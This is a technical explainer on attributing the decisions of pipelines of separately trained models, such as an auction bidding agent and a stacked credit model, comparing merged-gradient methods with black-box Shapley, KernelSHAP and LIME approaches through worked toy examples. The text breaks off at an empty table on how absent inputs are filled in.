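# Explaining a Pipeline of Separately Trained Models as One System

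## A decision made by separately trained models, and what it means to explain it

Many automated decisions come from a chain of learned models. The first model turns raw data into a few numbers, another model takes those numbers as its input, and the last one produces the result that somebody acts on, such as a bid in an auction, a refused loan, or a label on an image. Such a chain is a *pipeline*, each separately trained model in it is a *stage*, and the numbers that one stage passes to the next are the *interface values*. Methods for explaining a model's output mostly assume a single model with meaningful inputs. In a pipeline, the final model's inputs are another model's outputs, so an accurate explanation in terms of those inputs may not help the person who asked for it understand the decision.

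Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, write a pipeline of $k$ stages as a composition of functions:

$$f(x) = h_k(h_{k-1}(\dots h_1(x) \dots))$$

Here $x$ is the list of raw inputs, $h_i$ is stage $i$, and each stage has as many outputs as the next stage has inputs. A stage may contain several models side by side and may pass some raw inputs along unchanged, so the definition covers more than single-file chains. After training, the whole composition is one function with one output for each input (leaving random draws aside), so there is a definite thing to explain, and the difficulty arises where one stage connects to the next.

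Chen and colleagues name three common kinds of pipeline. In stacked generalization, a "meta-learner" combines the predictions of several "base learners". Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built one for credit risk. Four ensembles of decision trees and one neural network each turn a loan application, coded as 17 numbers, into a probability of default, and a small network combines the five probabilities into one. In feature extraction, a neural network condenses raw data into features for another type of model. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an image network feeds a tree model that decides whether a handwritten digit is a zero. The third kind uses consumer scores, such as the credit score that a bank feeds into its own model of a loan applicant.

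### The bidding agent

The main case here comes from online advertising. Ad exchanges auction the chance to show somebody an ad in real time, billions of times a day according to Amazon Science's *Amazon scientists win best-paper award for ad auction simulator*. Bidders risk overpaying if they offer too much and losing the opportunity if they offer too little. Theory gives limited guidance on how much to bid, so bidders learn by trial and error, which is expensive with real money. The article describes AuctionGym, a simulator that lets researchers do the trial and error with synthetic auctions. Each simulated bidder has a private catalogue of ads and private valuations of what those ads are meant to achieve.

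In a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Explaining AuctionGym Policies with Gradient Based Attribution Algorithms*, Chrysopoulos (2023) trained bidding agents in the AuctionGym simulator and then tried to explain their bids. Each agent works in two steps.

It starts from a context vector $x$, a list of numbers that describes the opportunity on offer. For every ad $a$ in its catalogue the agent holds a fixed value $v_a$, which is what a click (or a sale) is worth to the advertiser. An *allocation model*, in this case a Bayesian logistic regression, estimates the click rate $\hat{p}(x,a)$, the probability that a click follows if the agent shows ad $a$ in context $x$. The agent then picks the ad with the highest expected worth:

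$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; v_a \cdot \hat{p}(x,a)$$

Argmax returns the option with the largest score and discards the rest. It is the standard example of a *hard choice*, a step where a tiny change in the input can change the output abruptly.

The allocation model then passes two numbers, the value and the estimated click rate of the winning ad, to a *policy network*. The policy network doesn't receive the context vector, so the context can affect the bid only through those two numbers. The network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. The agent draws a *shading factor* $\gamma$ from that curve and bids $v_a \cdot \gamma$. Shading is necessary because most online ad auctions are now first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder who offers exactly what an opportunity is worth can expect to gain nothing from winning it.

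The first step also includes deliberate noise. When choosing an ad, the agent randomly perturbs the parameters of the click-rate regression so that it occasionally tries an ad that does not look best. But it gives the policy network the unperturbed estimate. The value that helps pick the ad therefore differs slightly from the one that helps set the bid, even though both are called the click rate.

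### Why engineers train the stages apart

The immediate reason for training the bidding agent's two models separately is the argmax that picks the winning ad. Neural networks learn by following gradients, the rates at which an output changes when an input or a parameter changes slightly. A slight change in an estimated click rate almost never changes which ad wins, so the choice of ad has a gradient of zero and gives the allocation model nothing to learn from. Chrysopoulos notes that the two models lack a differentiable connection and so have to be trained in sequence. Their tasks also differ, since the allocation model has to predict clicks and the policy network has to earn a profit. The thesis writes this profit as $U = W(V - P)$, which is the value of the ad minus the price paid if the agent wins the auction ($W = 1$), and zero if it loses.

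Base learners in a stacked model are overconfident about examples they have memorised, and a meta-learner trained on those predictions would learn to give them too much weight. Pratama and Tseng avoid this by training the meta-learner only on held-out predictions. They split the training data into five parts, refit every base learner on four, use it to score the fifth, and repeat until every application has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Training all the models jointly on the same rows would remove this safeguard.

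Models are also trained separately for more mundane reasons. Decision trees split their inputs at thresholds and provide no gradient, so a network stacked on top of them cannot pass a training signal back through them. Sometimes different companies own the stages, as when a bank buys a credit score from another company.

The obstacles to training the models jointly also make it harder to explain them as one system. A join that blocks gradients during training also blocks any explanation method that relies on gradients, as Chrysopoulos points out for the bidding agent. A company that refuses to share its model for joint training will also refuse to share it for an audit of the whole chain.

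### Attributions and baselines

An explanation of an agent can cover its whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts over 250 papers on learning agents partly by which of these they explain. For a pipeline, the question is easiest to state for a single action, such as why the agent bid a particular amount for a particular opportunity.

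Chen and colleagues, Pratama and Tseng, and Chrysopoulos all answer that kind of question with attributions, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines formally. For a function $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, an *attribution* relative to a baseline $x'$ is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$. Each $a_i$ is in the same units as the output, so if $F(x)$ is a bid in pence, each $a_i$ is also in pence.

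The *baseline* is the reference input against which an explanation compares the actual input. People assign blame by imagining the cause absent, but a model cannot run with an input missing, so something has to represent its absence. For image models, this is usually a black image. Changing the baseline changes the question that the explanation answers, even when the model and the input stay the same. Chen and colleagues, for example, explain a mortality model's prediction for a 74-year-old man by averaging over a set of baselines. Compared with the general population, his age and sex get much of the credit. Compared with other older men, his sex gets none, his age gets less, and his physical activity gets much more.

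In a pipeline, the baseline for the raw inputs also determines the baseline for each later stage. Running it through stage one produces the interface values that serve as the baseline for stage two.

Most of the methods below share a bookkeeping rule called *completeness*, also known as efficiency or local accuracy:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. If a bid is 0.5 higher than the baseline bid, the contributions sum to 0.5. This is a useful but weak check on an explanation, because there are infinitely many ways to split 0.5 among several inputs and all of them pass.

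### Two ways of splitting the credit

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out how it carries over to models. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and write $F(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S})$ for the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The share of input $i$ is

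$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}; x'_{N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})}) - F(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S}) \right]$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when input $i$ is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the inputs can be switched one at a time. The fraction in front of the bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Completeness follows because the changes in any single order add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The calculation requires only outputs, not gradients, so it works on trees, networks and discontinuous functions.

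Sundararajan and Najmi object that many different quantities go by this name. The version above, which they call Baseline Shapley, switches an input off by giving it its baseline value. Another version averages the output over the training examples that agree with the inputs already switched on. Although this sounds more realistic, it can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use, just because that input is correlated with one it does use. When they trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the averaging version gave the other seven non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. The baseline version is therefore better for explaining what a deployed pipeline computes.

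*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, takes a different route between the same two points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

This method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. At each point along the way, it measures how steeply the output rises with $x_i$. The attribution to $x_i$ is the average of those slopes times the change in $x_i$ from its baseline value. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough, far fewer than it would take to go through all the orders of ten thousand pixels.

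The method requires $F$ to have usable gradients, which rules out tree ensembles. Its proof of completeness also requires $F$ to be continuous everywhere, a condition stated in a footnote. A pipeline that selects the top-scoring option at an intermediate step does not meet this condition, because its output can jump when the selection changes. The gradients on either side of the jump do not capture it.

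Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole rise to $x_1$, because it is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because whichever input is switched on last produces the entire rise, and each is last half of the time. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

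They also argued that their method, integrated gradients, was the canonical one, on the grounds that it alone satisfied certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It supplies four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. The method therefore has a principled defence, but only for those who accept the axioms. When two explanations of a pipeline differ, the cause may be the rule for splitting credit rather than how the stages were handled.

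### The two-ad example

A toy version of the bidding agent makes the problem concrete. It has two raw inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two ads.

- Ad A is worth 1 and has click rate $0.4 + 0.1x_1$.
- Ad B is worth 2 and has click rate $0.1 + 0.3x_2$.

Stage one multiplies value by click rate for each ad, picks the ad with the larger product, and passes on its value $v$ and click rate $p$. Stage two bids $v \cdot (0.3 + 0.5p)$. There is no noise anywhere, and the bracket plays the role of the shading factor. (The rule is there for easy arithmetic. As a bidding strategy it is poor, since in both of the cases below it offers more than the ad can be expected to earn.)

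Take $(0,0)$ as the baseline and $(1,1)$ as the input to explain.

| | Ad A: value × click rate | Ad B: value × click rate | Choice | $v$ | $p$ | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Input (1,1) | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | B | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The choice flips from A to B and the bid doubles. There is a rise of 0.5 to account for.

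The easiest option is to explain only the model that sets the bid. This second stage is a smooth function of two numbers, so any standard method will run on it. Its baseline is $(v, p) = (1, 0.4)$ and its input is $(2, 0.4)$. Since $p$ is the same in both, it gets an attribution of 0 from both the Shapley value and integrated gradients. For the Shapley value, switching $v$ from 1 to 2 raises the bid by 0.5 whether $v$ is switched first or last. For integrated gradients, the slope of the bid in $v$ is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$ all along the line, and $v$ increases by 1. Here both methods give complete attributions of 0.5 to $v$ and 0 to $p$.

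This explanation correctly describes stage two but is close to useless as an account of the bid. It leaves out $x_1$ and $x_2$, the only things that differ between the two situations, and relies instead on the ad's value, which is fixed at 1 for ad A and 2 for ad B. The value $v$ went up only because the agent switched from ad A to ad B, and it switched because $x_2$ raised ad B's click rate from 0.1 to 0.4. An advertiser who read this explanation would wrongly conclude that click rates had nothing to do with the higher bid.

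The share for $p$ is zero partly because the numbers make ad A's click rate at the baseline equal to ad B's at the input. Removing this coincidence would not help much. If ad B's click rate were 0.5, the bid would be 1.1, and both methods would attribute 0.525 of the 0.6 rise to $v$ and 0.075 to $p$. The raw inputs would still be missing from the explanation, and the share for $p$ would still depend on comparing the click rates of two different ads.

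Explaining only the click-rate model, at the other end of the chain, is no better, because the explanation covers the raw inputs but not the amount of the bid. Pratama and Tseng raise the general objection that no single base learner in their credit ensemble decides on the loan, so explaining one of them means explaining the wrong model. Chrysopoulos wanted a single explanation of the bidding agent that starts at the raw inputs and ends at the decision, and anybody affected by a pipeline presumably wants the same.

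There are four main ways to try to explain the whole pipeline's decision. The first is to merge the stages into one differentiable model, replacing the hard choice so that gradients run from the bid back to the context, as Chrysopoulos did. The second is to treat the pipeline as a black box and observe its outputs when its inputs are altered. *Explaining the auction gym doubly robust bidding estimator* (Jain, 2023) does this for the same type of agent. The third, used by Chen and colleagues, works backward from model to model, attributing the last stage's output to the interface values and then splitting each of those shares among the inputs of the stage before. The fourth is to identify which stage was responsible for the decision. In the two-ad example, this means finding out whether the bid rose because the agent chose a different ad or because the bidding rule responded to a different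 click rate.

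## The case for merging the stages into one differentiable model

A pipeline of neural networks is already one calculation, stored as separate models because engineers trained them separately. Merging joins the models into a single computation graph, the record of arithmetic steps that a library such as PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients. In a merged bidding agent, gradients run from the bid back through the policy network, the two interface values, and the click-rate model to the context vector.

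The main advantage of merging the stages is that the explanation comes from the system's own computations. The merged model uses the same weights as the deployed stages, so explaining it doesn't require fitting a simpler model that may imitate the pipeline poorly.

Explaining a merged model also takes little compute. One backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every input, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of inputs. DeepLIFT, the method that Chrysopoulos relied on most, needs one forward and one backward pass per explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which presents another gradient-based method, reports a time of under a millisecond per case on tabular data, fast enough for a lender to attach a reason code to every refused application. That measurement covers single models, and a merged pipeline would take somewhat longer because it is deeper.

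The third advantage is that an analyst can assign credit at the interface between stages as well as at the raw inputs, and so see how much of a change in the bid came through the click rate and how much through the ad's value.

This approach requires access to the weights of every stage and usable gradients in each. Published examples of explained merged pipelines appear scarce. Chrysopoulos's bidding agent is the clearest, and the closest work from 2026 is on the internals of single networks.

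### Building the merged model and checking it

Chrysopoulos calls joining the two models "relatively easy" and treats the argmax between them as the harder problem.

The engineer first freezes the trained weights and puts each stage into the mode it uses in deployment, since some layers behave differently during training. Recurrent networks running on a graphics card may raise an error when gradients are computed outside training mode. The *FAQ* for Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, recommends disabling the acceleration library that causes the error, so the stage can stay in deployment mode.

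A wrapper module then holds the stages and calls them in order. The same FAQ shows a wrapper for one model, which stores the model, unpacks the inputs and passes them on. Every raw input that should receive credit has to enter the wrapper as an input, because Captum computes no attributions for "additional arguments". If a raw input is used only by stage two and the engineer supplies it as an additional argument, the merged model will run correctly, but the explanation will leave that input out.

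The wrapper must also reproduce every conversion that the deployed code performs between stages, such as changing units, rescaling, clipping or reordering the features. Mistakes here are easy to miss because a network accepts any input of the right shape. Suppose the wrapper swaps $v$ and $p$ in the two-ad example. At the baseline, stage two receives $(0.4, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0.4)$ and outputs a bid of 0.32 instead of 0.5. At the input, it outputs 0.52 instead of 1.0, and both wrong bids look plausible.

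The conversions have to stay inside the graph as well. If the code turns a tensor (PyTorch's array type) into an ordinary number, the output will still be right, but no gradient will get past that point. Rounding a credit score to a whole number has much the same effect, because the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere.

The engineer then checks that the merged model is equivalent to the original pipeline by running both on held-out inputs and comparing their final outputs and interface values, which helps locate any error. If the stages were copied exactly, the differences should be no larger than floating-point rounding. The check should also include some of the points between the baseline and the input at which integrated gradients evaluates the model, because these may not resemble anything in the held-out data.

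Chrysopoulos's merged agent would fail a strict version of this check because it leaves out the deliberate noise in the real agent's choice of ad. The noise led to a different ad in about 3 to 4% of cases. He considered this close enough for explaining agents at the end of training, but not while they were still learning.

Finally, the analyst has to choose a baseline and a single output to explain. According to Captum's *DeepLift* page, the library uses a baseline of zero for every input if the user supplies none. A merged credit model takes raw inputs, so a baseline of zero could mean an applicant aged 0 with no income. Chrysopoulos used the mean context vector instead. Attribution methods explain one number at a time, but the policy network outputs two, so either the wrapper has to return a single bid or the analyst has to choose which output to explain.

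### How gradients cross the interface

Write $z_j$ for the interface values, which are $v$ and $p$ in the two-ad example. The chain rule gives the slope of the final output in a raw input:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope of the final output in a raw input is a sum with one term for each interface value. Each term is the output's slope in that interface value times the interface value's slope in the raw input. While ad A is winning, the bid rises by 0.5 per unit of $p$ and $p$ rises by 0.1 per unit of $x_1$, so the bid's slope in $x_1$ is 0.05. While ad B is winning, $v$ is 2, so the bid rises by 1 per unit of $p$. Since $p$ rises by 0.3 per unit of $x_2$, the bid's slope in $x_2$ is 0.3.

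The gradient at the actual input can be misleading on its own. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) shows this with a unit that has reached its maximum output. In a simple version, stage one computes $y = 2x$ and stage two returns $y$ capped at 1. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 1$, but the gradient at the input is 0 because the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by accumulating the gradient along the path from baseline to input. The gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1.

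### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT reaches the same answer without walking the path. It runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input, and for each nonlinear unit compares the two results. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, defines the *rescale rule* for a unit with one input $u$ and output $y$ by the multiplier

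$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u}$$

where $\Delta$ means the difference from the baseline run. The multiplier replaces the unit's gradient. Linear layers keep their ordinary weights, and multipliers combine by a chain rule of their own, so they can cross an interface between stages just as gradients do. In the ceiling example, stage one has multiplier 2. Stage two has multiplier $1/2$, because its input rises from 0 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The product is 1, and multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives an attribution of 1.

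When a unit's input is almost the same in both runs, the division becomes numerically unstable, so Captum's source code uses the ordinary gradient instead. The code has a separate rule for products of two changing quantities, which matters for a bid that multiplies an ad's value by a shading factor. Suppose the value rises from 1 to 2 and the factor from 0.4 to 0.5, so that the bid rises by 0.6. Gradients at the actual input would assign 0.5 to the value and 0.2 to the factor, which add up to 0.1 more than the bid's rise. Captum's rule assigns 0.45 and 0.15, which are the Shapley values for this two-input product.

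Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) acknowledge a drawback of the shortcut in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. DeepLIFT is not *implementation invariant*, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem.

This matters more for a merged model than for an ordinary one because someone has to write the connection between the stages. Suppose stage one outputs $x_1 - 1$, stage two subtracts $x_2$ and returns the result or zero, whichever is larger, and $x_2$ is never negative. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(3, 1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the rescale rule gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. Now suppose an engineer replaces any negative output from stage one with zero before stage two uses it. The final output never changes, since stage two would have returned zero in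 those cases anyway, but the attributions become 2 and −1. Both versions also pass the completeness test, so the engineer can't use that test or the final outputs to choose between the two explanations. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions.

Captum places further limits on how the model is written:

- Its DeepLIFT attaches hooks, small functions that intercept the backward pass, to the network's modules. The FAQ says each activation must therefore be a module in its own right. The source code has since gained rules for many operations written as plain functions, including ReLU, softmax, multiplication, division and max, which eases this restriction.
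- No module may appear twice in the calculation. A bidder that runs one neural click-rate model separately for each ad would break this rule, and so would two stages that share an activation module.
- Models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler don't support hooks. If another team supplies its stage only in that form, DeepLIFT and the layer-level methods below are unavailable for it.
- Built-in recurrent layers hide their internal activations, so the rescale rule cannot reach them.

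If the code has no rule for a nonlinear layer, it may use the ordinary gradient without raising an error. The only warning is then that the attributions no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline. Captum can return this discrepancy as the *convergence delta*, which is worth checking when explaining a merged model.

### Reading the credit at the interface

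Once the stages share a graph, an interface value is just a unit in a hidden layer, and methods for explaining hidden units apply to it. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the *conductance* of a hidden unit as the part of integrated gradients that flows through it. For raw input $x_i$ and interface value $z_j$,

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{i}^{\,j} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

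with both slopes taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the path. This is a single term of the chain rule, added up along the path. Computing it for every pair gives a grid with a row for each raw input and a column for each interface value. The rows add up to the integrated gradients of the raw inputs, and the columns to the total conductance of each interface value. For a pipeline without jumps, the whole grid adds up to the change in the output. An auditor of a credit pipeline could then read off how much of an applicant's income counted through a bought-in credit score and how much through the bank's own risk estimate.

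The original formula was awkward to compute, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the total conductance of an interface value simplifies. The sum over raw inputs can move inside the integral, where the chain rule collapses it into the rate at which $z_j$ itself changes along the path:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} \cdot \frac{d z_j}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

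This is integrated gradients applied to the interface, except that the interface values follow the curve stage one produces as the raw inputs move in a straight line. Explaining stage two alone would instead move $v$ and $p$ in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones, possibly through combinations that stage one never outputs. The merged model avoids those combinations, although the raw inputs along the path may still be unrealistic.

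The evidence that conductance identifies important units comes from single networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten highest-conductance filters for each of those 100 images in a large image classifier and switched them off one at a time. Conductance correlated at 0.79 with the resulting drop in the classifier's score. A simpler measure, the unit's value times its gradient, correlated at 0.92, though they argue that this test artificially favours it. In another test, they trained small classifiers on only five filters chosen by each measure. Over four tasks, the classifiers using conductance were right 69% of the time, compared with 57% for the simpler measure. These results support using conductance to rank thousands of filters. They provide less evidence about the amounts it assigns, which matter more than the ranking when there are only two interface values.

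Shrikumar and colleagues tested how accurately attributions predict the size of changes in a network's output. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they reset a tenth of the units in a layer to their baseline values and compared the actual change in output with the predicted one. In the second layer, the average error was 256 for conductance, 255 for DeepLIFT with the rescale rule alone, and 146 for DeepLIFT with its default settings, which add a more elaborate rule called RevealCancel. DeepLIFT was also many times faster than conductance. But Captum implements only the rescale rule, so using Captum's DeepLIFT on a pipeline merged in PyTorch would bring the speed without the gain in accuracy, at least if this one network is typical.

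Software for computing interface credit is readily available. Captum's *Layer Attribution* page describes a conductance function that takes 50 steps by default and reports a convergence delta. The chosen layer must have a single tensor as its input or output, so a wrapper for the bidding agent should pack $v$ and $p$ into one tensor. The explanation library SHAP has a related method that averages gradients over a set of baselines and returns credit at a layer's input if the user specifies the layer.

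*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) presents a similar idea for graph networks that process several views of the same data and then fuse them. It recommends measuring each view's contribution before the fusion, either at the internal join or at that view's own inputs, because a view that matters locally can look unimportant when measured after it.

### Merged gradients on the two-ad example

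The two-ad example is easy to merge because each stage is a line of arithmetic and the argmax can stay unchanged. The merged model computes the same function as the original pipeline, so it passes the equivalence check on every input.

Integrated gradients works for a small change, such as moving from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(0.3, 0.3)$. At that input, ad A is worth 0.43 and ad B 0.38, so the choice stays the same. The bid rises from 0.5 to 0.515, and integrated gradients attributes all 0.015 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, which affects only the losing ad.

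The input to explain, however, is $(1, 1)$. On the straight path to it, both inputs equal $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. Ad A's expected worth is $0.4 + 0.1\alpha$ and ad B's is $0.2 + 0.6\alpha$. The choice flips at $\alpha = 0.4$, where the two are equal.

| Part of the path | Chosen ad | Bid | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | A | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 0 |
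| At 0.4 | A to B | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 1 | B | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Total | | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The bid rose by 0.50 and the attributions account for 0.20. The missing 0.30 is the jump at the flip.

The jump comes from $v$. Multiplying out the bidding rule gives $0.3v + 0.5vp$. At the flip, $v$ rises from 1 to 2 and $p$ drops from 0.44 to 0.22, so both ads have the same expected worth, $vp = 0.44$. The second term therefore stays the same, while the first doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

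A sharp corner in the function, unlike a jump, would not have caused this problem. A ReLU unit has a corner at zero, but adding up the slopes on either side of it still gives the full change in the unit's output.

The convergence delta would show the gap. Such a discrepancy often means that the path has too few steps, but here it would stay at about 0.30 with either 50 steps or 5,000. A discrepancy that persists as steps are added is a good sign of a hard choice somewhere in the pipeline.

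At the interface between the stages, the merged gradients give no credit to the ad's value $v$. Because $v$ is constant between jumps, its slope in both raw inputs is zero there, so its conductance is 0 and the click rate $p$ gets all of the 0.20. Explaining stage two alone gave 0.5 to $v$ and nothing to $p$. An analyst who trusted the merged gradients would conclude that the ad's value had no influence on the bid, even though the change in value caused the largest single movement in it.

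The answer can also depend on how the software approximates conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues multiply each gradient by the actual change in the unit's value between one step and the next, which includes any jump. With very small steps, their formula gives 0.41 to $v$ and −0.02 to $p$ in the two-ad example. The total, 0.39, is closer to the correct 0.50 but still too low, because the formula uses slopes from just after the flip to describe a change that began before it. The formula also assigns credit only at the interface. Carrying that credit back to $x_1$ and $x_2$ requires a replacement for the argmax or a method that doesn't use gradients.

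## The case for treating the whole pipeline as a black box

Black-box methods need no gradients. An analyst changes the pipeline's inputs, records the final outputs, and computes attributions from the differences, as Jain did for an AuctionGym bidder. The argmax that left 0.30 of the bid unexplained in the merged model is not a problem for these methods, because the jump it causes appears in the recorded bids like any other change.

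The best reason to treat the pipeline as a black box is that the explanation describes the deployed system. Real pipelines mix neural networks with decision trees, lookup tables, rounding, spending caps and hand-written rules. A black-box analyst doesn't have to rewrite any of these parts or check a copy against the original. If the deployed code has a bug in the conversion between two stages, the bug affects both the decision and the explanation.

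Pipeline changes are also easier to handle with a black-box approach. If a team swaps the click-rate regression for a tree ensemble, a merged model needs new code and a differentiable replacement for the trees. The black-box script runs as before, but the analyst has to repeat the queries because the old explanations no longer apply.

### Shapley values from random orderings

With two inputs and one baseline, there are only four combinations to query. In the two-ad example, they give these bids:

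| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Chosen ad | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | B | 1.00 |

Switching on $x_1$ first raises the bid by 0.05, and then switching on $x_2$ raises it by another 0.45. In the opposite order, $x_2$ raises it by 0.5 and $x_1$ adds nothing, because ad A has already lost. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.025 for $x_1$ and 0.475 for $x_2$, which add up to the full rise of 0.5. The merged gradients gave $x_2$ only 0.18.

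A pipeline with many inputs has too many orderings to try them all, so *permutation sampling* uses a random selection:

1. Shuffle the inputs into a random order.
2. Query the pipeline at the baseline.
3. Switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time in that order, querying after each switch.
4. Credit each input with the change in output that followed its switch.
5. Repeat with new orderings and average the credits.

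*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, classifies permutation sampling as unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average, though any single estimate can be off. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) states that the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it takes four times as many orderings.

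In the two-ad example, a single ordering gives $x_1$ a credit of either 0.05 or 0, so it is always off by 0.025. Averaged over 100 orderings, the typical error is 0.0025, which is a tenth of $x_1$'s Shapley value but only about half a percent of $x_2$'s. Small attributions therefore need many more samples to be reliable. The completeness check doesn't detect this error, because the credits from each ordering already add up to 0.5.

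### Shapley values from a regression

*KernelSHAP* gets at the same values by fitting a linear model to the pipeline's outputs. Write $F_S$ for the output with only the inputs in the set $S$ switched on. The analyst looks for the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} w(|S|) \Big( F_S - F_\emptyset - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{s\,(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$$

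under the condition that they add up to $F_N - F_\emptyset$, the full change in the output. The bracket is the error made by pretending that each input adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the others. The weights favour very small and very large sets. With ten inputs, a set of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a set of five.

If the sum runs over every possible set, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a 1988 paper. KernelSHAP saves queries by running the regression on a random sample of sets. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) points out that each query in a regression also informs the estimates for all inputs, whereas a query in a direct sampling method informs those for at most two.

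For the two ads, the only sets in the sum are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, with equal weights. Minimising $(0.05 - \phi_1)^2 + (0.5 - \phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 0.5$ again gives 0.025 and 0.475. Sampling only $\{x_1\}$ would give 0.05 and 0.45, the same values as a single ordering.

### LIME's local linear fit

*LIME* is an older method that also fits a linear model. The analyst makes many altered copies of the input, runs each through the pipeline, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and often using only a few input features. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Unlike KernelSHAP, LIME lets the analyst choose the weights and doesn't require the coefficients to add up to a fixed total.

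Suppose the altered copies of $(1, 1)$ are the four combinations in the table above, and a copy's weight halves for each input set to its baseline value. The weighted fit gives 0.017 to $x_1$ and 0.467 to $x_2$. The inputs rank in the same order as under the Shapley values, but their attributions sum to 0.483 instead of 0.5.

LIME can also make its copies by changing the numbers slightly. If no change exceeds 0.3, ad B wins in every copy, and the fit finds a slope of 0 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_2$. These slopes correctly describe how the bid responds to small changes around $(1, 1)$, but they don't reflect the switch from ad A to ad B, which produced most of the rise from the baseline. When a pipeline contains a hard choice, the size of the neighbourhood therefore determines whether the explanation reflects that choice, and LIME has no general rule for setting the size.

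### What to put in place of an absent input

The calculations so far replaced absent inputs with one baseline value. Most applications instead draw the replacements from past cases, in one of two ways.

An *independent* fill-in draws the absent inputs from past cases without regard to the inputs that stay. A *conditional* fill-in, the averaging version that Sundararajan and Najmi criticise, draws them only from past cases that match the inputs that stay. The choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in past auctions, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The average bid was 0.75, so an explanation of the bid of 1.0 at $(1, 1)$ must account for the difference of 0.25.

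| Fill-in | Average bid, only $x_1 = 1$ kept | Average bid, only $x_2 = 1$ kept | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
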